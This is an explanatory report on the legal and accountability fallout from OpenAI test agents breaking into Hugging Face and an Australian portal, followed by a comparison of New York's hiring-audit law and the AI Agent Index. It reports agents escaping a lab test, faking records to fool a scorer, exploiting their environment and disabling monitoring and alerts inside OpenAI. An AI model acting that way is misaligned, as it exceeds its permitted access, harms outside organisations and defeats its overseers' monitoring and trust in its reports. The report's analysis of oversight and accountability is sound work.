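### OpenAI controlled the investigation

OpenAI decided which dates the METR team could investigate, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. The team did not accept payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It could not query the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away after the incident.

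OpenAI was fairly generous within these limits. It first offered the investigators two days and about 285 transcripts it had selected. When they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions described in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The larger restriction was on the questions. The agreement excluded:

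- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
- how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems
- whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly
- whether its planned remedies would work

The investigators also couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. Axios reports that OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that one training run had rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their tools failed. That finding matters for deciding who was responsible, but its only source is the company under investigation.

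Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. In Bovens's terms, they were at best a weak forum, because they could question OpenAI about only part of its conduct, depended on its goodwill and could impose no consequences.

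The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. OpenAI plans better monitoring and a more centralised process for responding to incidents. However, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) recounts OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

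### Who had to be told, and by when

Several laws require companies to report incidents, but they have different triggers and recipients.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must tell whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a very powerful model | The developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
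| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system on the EU market | The provider tells the national market surveillance authority | Normally 15 days at most; 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The provider tells the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
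| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | The controller of the data tells its data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Australia's Privacy Act | A personal data breach likely to cause serious harm | The organisation that held the data tells the Information Commissioner and the people affected | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach |

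#### SB 53

California's law on the most powerful AI models, which took effect in January 2026, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or stealing a model and the other from the developer losing control of it. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and a California State Assembly analysis gives the threshold for that as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither break-in is known to have come close to that threshold.

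The fourth kind is harder to dismiss. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Incidents don't count if they happen in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, not whether agents would fake their own records. The July incident might therefore be reportable if faking records counts as deceiving OpenAI, even though most of the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Both points are debatable. The state considered the hack below the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first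 AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 5 August at the latest, 15 days after its own announcement. The METR team's findings about faked records came three weeks after that, but a developer can amend its report. Failing to comply can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

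A report would not necessarily have helped the victims, and OpenAI could have complied fully without Australia being told. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The section doesn't mention foreign governments or the companies that an agent has attacked. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

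OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, so a poor definition in California could spread.

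#### The AI Act

Article 73 did not apply to either break-in. It covers high-risk systems, and the rules for those did not yet apply in June or July.

Article 55 is more relevant because it has applied to providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Serious incidents include serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection law. Whether access to five datasets counts as one depends largely on what they contained.

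"Without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline, but the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, gives providers five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. If the code applied to the July attack, OpenAI should have reported it by 26 July at the latest. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not have included the AI Office.

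#### Data breaches

Data-breach rules generally require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, which makes sense when the intruder is a criminal who won't report it. Hugging Face knew of the intrusion by 13 July, so if the datasets contained personal data and the GDPR applied, it had until 16 July to tell a regulator. California's breach law would have given it until 12 August to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information the agents had acquired. These rules did not require OpenAI to report a breach of another organisation's data.

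The Medicare breach shows the flaw in this arrangement. The time limit for reporting could not start until the Australian body responsible for the portal learned of the intrusion, and by September at least two months had passed. If an agent had copied patients' records, those patients would have been unaware of it for all that time.

Under a better rule, a company that finds out its agent has entered a system without permission would have to tell the system's owner within a few days. The company wouldn't first have to decide whether the harm was catastrophic or whether the files contained personal data. It would know which agent was involved and could hand over the log.

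Even under this rule, the deadline would run only from discovery, as it does under SB 53 and the GDPR. A company that monitors its agents badly discovers incidents later and so gets a later deadline. The rule would also need to require companies to look for incidents, for example by checking their agents' outgoing connections every day.

### Does the AI Act's research exemption apply?

The AI Act doesn't cover research, testing or development of a model before its provider puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't apply to the tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

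They have a good case for the research model, which ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told the METR team that it had not intended this model for production, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. In practice, developers also need to find out how well a model can hack before they sell it, and the EU shouldn't give them a reason to test less.

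The case for exemption is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market and so past the stage the exemption covers. If Sol ran 5% of the 700 attacking agents, it ran about 35. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version without the usual filters against cyberattacks. But the duties in Article 55 apply to the model, and removing a filter around it doesn't obviously create a new model.

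Another argument against the exemption is that it excludes "testing in real world conditions", and the agents acted on Hugging Face's real servers. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to collect data. OpenAI had planned a laboratory test, which went wrong, so a court could find that this was not real-world testing. That would be an odd result, because a company that carefully arranged a real-world trial would have more duties than one that let its agents escape.

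The Act's preamble supports both sides. It states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but it also excludes models used solely for research before release. The Commission probably has a stronger case if it concentrates on Sol than if it tries to apply the Act to the research model.

The exemption also covers only the AI Act, so research must still comply with other EU law, including the GDPR. Whether the exemption applies to the June breach depends on whether OpenAI was testing the agent and whether its model was already on sale.

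### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories. The first is unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. The second is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares.

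The complaint contains allegations that Bonta still has to prove. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded to the lawsuit in an email quoted by Boone.

| Bonta's allegation | OpenAI's reply | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment | The suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified | OpenAI's own investigation found earlier warning signs; the METR team did not assess the safeguards |
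| OpenAI misled the public about safety | It has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident | These reports came after the attack, so they don't show whether earlier promises were true |
| OpenAI obstructed the attorney general's investigation | It has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so | None from outside the dispute |

Pusateri's first reply may help Bonta. If every major lab has seen agents behave like this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The reply is a better argument against treating OpenAI as unusually careless.

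Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The others may include minor cases that never left OpenAI's computers, but outsiders can't tell without the list. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the investigators OpenAI invited saw far more of the record than the state's attorney general could obtain by subpoena.

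The nuisance claim is less conventional than the unfair competition claim, which a court can judge by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did. The July attack harmed a particular company, so to prove nuisance Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing threatens the public more generally. He points to several incidents and argues that any system connected to the internet could be at risk.

Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting every misleading statement to a customer could produce a far larger sum. In either case, the court order may matter more than the penalties, particularly if it requires outside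 monitoring.

Neither theory directly compensates Hugging Face or Australia for the cost of investigating. They would have to bring their own claims. In a Californian damages case, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defence that its agents had acted autonomously.

### Other lawsuits and inquiries

Four days before Bonta sued, several non-profit groups filed their own case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on unfair competition and lists the Australian breach among the incidents. The groups seek a court order, but as private plaintiffs under this law they must show that they lost money or property, which Bonta doesn't have to do.

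Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack, and that other states' attorneys general have made their own requests. A subpoena demands evidence and isn't a finding that the company broke the law.

The same is true of the demands from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC was investigating possible consumer protection violations. The FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive practices, which resembles Bonta's first theory, suits a case about broken safety promises better than one about an attack on a company that wasn't OpenAI's customer.

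Britain's ICO made inquiries in October and issued a call for evidence. It enforces data protection law, so it can ask whether agents reached personal data and who was the controller, but it has no general power over the safety of AI tests.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters on 4 December. It would first have to address the research exemption. Timing is also a problem, because its powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, after both break-ins. OpenAI's duty to report serious incidents was already in force, so the Commission may find it easier to ask what the company reported after that date than to punish it for the attack.

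## What organisations disclose in practice: New York's hiring law and the AI Agent Index

The public learned most of what it knows about OpenAI's break-ins after the attack on Hugging Face. Disclosure rules are supposed to inform people before anything goes wrong. Two groups of researchers have measured how much organisations publish. One studied employers in New York City, which has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. The other recorded what the developers of 30 leading AI agents had made public, mostly by choice.

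### What New York asks of employers

New York's Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three duties. The employer must have an independent auditor test the software every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the software and which qualifications and characteristics the software assesses. This notice must say that candidates can ask for a different selection process, but *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

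The most important figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of a group's applicants who pass ÷ share who pass in the most successful group

Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The agent in the Colorado example, which passed 30% of men and 24% of women, would have a ratio of 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8, just satisfying the rule even though the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

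Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 would have complied, though it might then face a claim under discrimination law. Audits may also differ from company to company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules don't settle whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the hiring process around it, or what evidence to collect.

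### The employer decides whether the law applies

Under the city's rules, software substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. The law would cover the employer in the recruitment example, because its agent rejects everyone rated below 60. If recruiters instead gave equal weight to the rating and their own reading of the CV, the employer could use the same scoring agent without an audit. Colorado's test is wider, since an output only has to be more than a minor factor in the outcome.

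Nobody outside the company can see how much weight a recruiter gives a score, and the recruiter may not know either. Jacob Metcalf, a co-author of *Null Compliance*, said employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). An earlier version of the law would have covered most AI hiring tools.

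### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents as a job seeker might. They searched each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes in total. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, so the results may not hold for warehouse jobs.

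*Null Compliance* reports that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. The students often ran out of time after clicking through well over a dozen pages. One employer that published an audit argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its software.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The study gives seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and they have different legal consequences.

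| Why the students might have found nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such software | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its software | Only if it is wrong |
| It uses the software but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the software |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the software |
| It has an audit but withholds the results to limit its legal risk | Yes |
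| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Perhaps, because the summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers call this "null compliance", and it makes a compliance rate impossible to calculate. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The compliance rate for posting audits would be about 5% if the law covered all 267 employers, but 28% if it covered only 50, including those 14.

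The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One other employer used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that some employers had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. A disclosure law can therefore change what companies do even if they disclose nothing.

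The published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. Only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people.

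Metaxa and colleagues (2025) later tried to collect every public audit, though the city keeps no central register. They knew of 116 by early November 2024 and report extensive difficulty finding the audits and extracting information from them.

### The Comptroller checks the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

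The DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached it. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, recount. (They write for a consultancy that sells AI audits.)

The DCWP had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditors' independence or their data. One company can have several violations, so these may involve fewer than 17 companies. All 32 came from lists of employers that had published audits, so they had at least tried to comply. The review didn't cover employers that had published no audit.

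In its reply, the DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very reassuring because most test complaints never reached the agency. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and declined to research why it received so few or to set up a process for finding violations itself. The Comptroller found that the law gives the DCWP the power to investigate proactively, contrary to what *Null Compliance* had assumed.

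The argument about resources has since weakened. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the city's mayor has expanded the DCWP's budget, staff and technical capacity. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions an early focus. Levine wants to enforce existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

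### Thirty agents, 45 questions each

The AI Agent Index covers the companies that develop agents, not the employers that use them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to do most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls without help, change things in its environment and adapt to new tasks. The agent or its developer also had to be prominent, for example with at least 10,000 online searches or a company valuation of at least $1 billion. The agent had to be a publicly available, general-purpose product usable without programming skills.

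The AI Agent Index covers 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. An agent that only screens CVs would have been too specialised to qualify.

For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, such as when it needs approval, how a user can stop it and who has tested it. They used public information available by the end of 2025 and ran no experiments. They wrote "None" if they confirmed that something didn't exist, and "None found" if they could find no information about it. Developers then had four weeks to correct their entries. About 23% responded, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

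The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). For the eight safety fields, they found none in 135 of 240 cases (56%).

| Subject | Findings for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | 4 have a safety report on the agent itself; 25 disclose no internal safety results; 3 have documented outside testing |
| Safety policies | 15 refer to a framework for AI safety; 10 have no documented framework |
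| Monitoring | 10 show users a detailed record of actions with the agent's reasoning; 6 show only summarised reasoning |
| Stopping | 20 have a documented way to pause or stop; 4 run autonomously without one |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 21 have no documented default |
| Identifying themselves to websites | 7 publish stable identifiers and network addresses; 6 use identifiers like those of an ordinary Chrome browser; 1 signs its requests cryptographically |

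The four safety reports matter because testing the language model alone can miss dangers that come from an agent's tools and memory, such as the leak caused by an instruction hidden in a CV. The index is inconsistent about the number of these reports, as one of its case studies counts only two. Developers had published capability scores for nine agents, often without any safety results, perhaps because good scores help sell the product.

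For many of the business platforms, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs. An employer that will have to keep logs under the AI Act should check this before buying. The platforms also generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with AI. The researchers compiled the index before August 2026, when the AI Act began placing this duty on providers.

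The index can't show whether developers have become more open. The previous edition covered 67 agents chosen by broader criteria, and only nine fields are the same in both editions.

### What public documents can't show

"None found" means only that the researchers couldn't find the information publicly. The developer may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the report. For example, an outside firm has tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze agents, but HubSpot has published neither the method nor the results.

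Logs are even harder to judge from outside. No employer should publish logs full of CVs, so outsiders can't distinguish a company with an excellent audit trail from one with none. The Cornell students similarly couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants, because they didn't apply for any jobs.

A completed field doesn't prove much either, and a full set of entries is a sign of openness rather than safety. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. But its entry for internal safety evaluations only refers to a section on misuse in the report on the underlying model, and its entry for known incidents, another of the eight fields, is a cyber-espionage campaign.

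An index of public products also leaves out systems that developers run internally. OpenAI published safety reports on two of its agents, ChatGPT Agent and Codex, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

### Why companies disclose so little

The vague scope of New York's law is the best-supported explanation for low disclosure there, since 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, and 26 replies are not many. Scope explains little about low disclosure in the AI Agent Index, because disclosing most of the information it covers was voluntary.

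Enforcement in New York was clearly weak, but it is harder to say how much this affected compliance. The students did their search within four months of the law taking effect, when employers could hardly have known how lax the DCWP would be. Levine's appointment may provide a better test. If many more employers post audits while the rules stay the same, stricter enforcement will probably be the reason.

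Employers may fear lawsuits more than they fear the DCWP. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, so one violation lasting a whole year would cost at most $547,500. An employer with a poor impact ratio could lose more by publishing it, because rejected applicants might use it in court. The auditors' accounts of clients who withheld their results support this explanation. So does one employer's decision to take down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, although that employer may have stopped using the software.

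Cost alone does not explain why organisations withhold information. The clients who withheld their audits had already paid for them, and developers could have corrected their entries in the index by replying to an email. The price of an audit may still deter small employers, but neither study measured this.

Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for not publishing an impact ratio, which compares how often different groups pass without revealing how the software works. Secrecy may still obstruct the audit, because employers and their auditors typically have no access to the supplier's model and training data. A developer might reasonably keep an agent's detailed instructions secret, but not whether users can stop the agent.

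Companies have a good reason to withhold details of an agent's defences that could help attackers. But the large AI companies are obvious targets and still publish the most about safety, and 18 of the 30 agents have programmes through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities. Security also doesn't explain why some agents look like ordinary browsers to websites. The motive is more likely commercial, because many websites try to block bots. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

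Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. New York's experience suggests that a requirement achieves little if each company can decide whether it applies. *Null Compliance* proposes covering any software that gives job seekers a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it, and collecting the audits in one place. The DCWP would then only need to show that an employer used the software. Employers would still fear lawsuits, because the city can't override federal discrimination law. A federal promise not to use published audits against employers would encourage disclosure, but at the expense of the applicants the audits are meant to protect.
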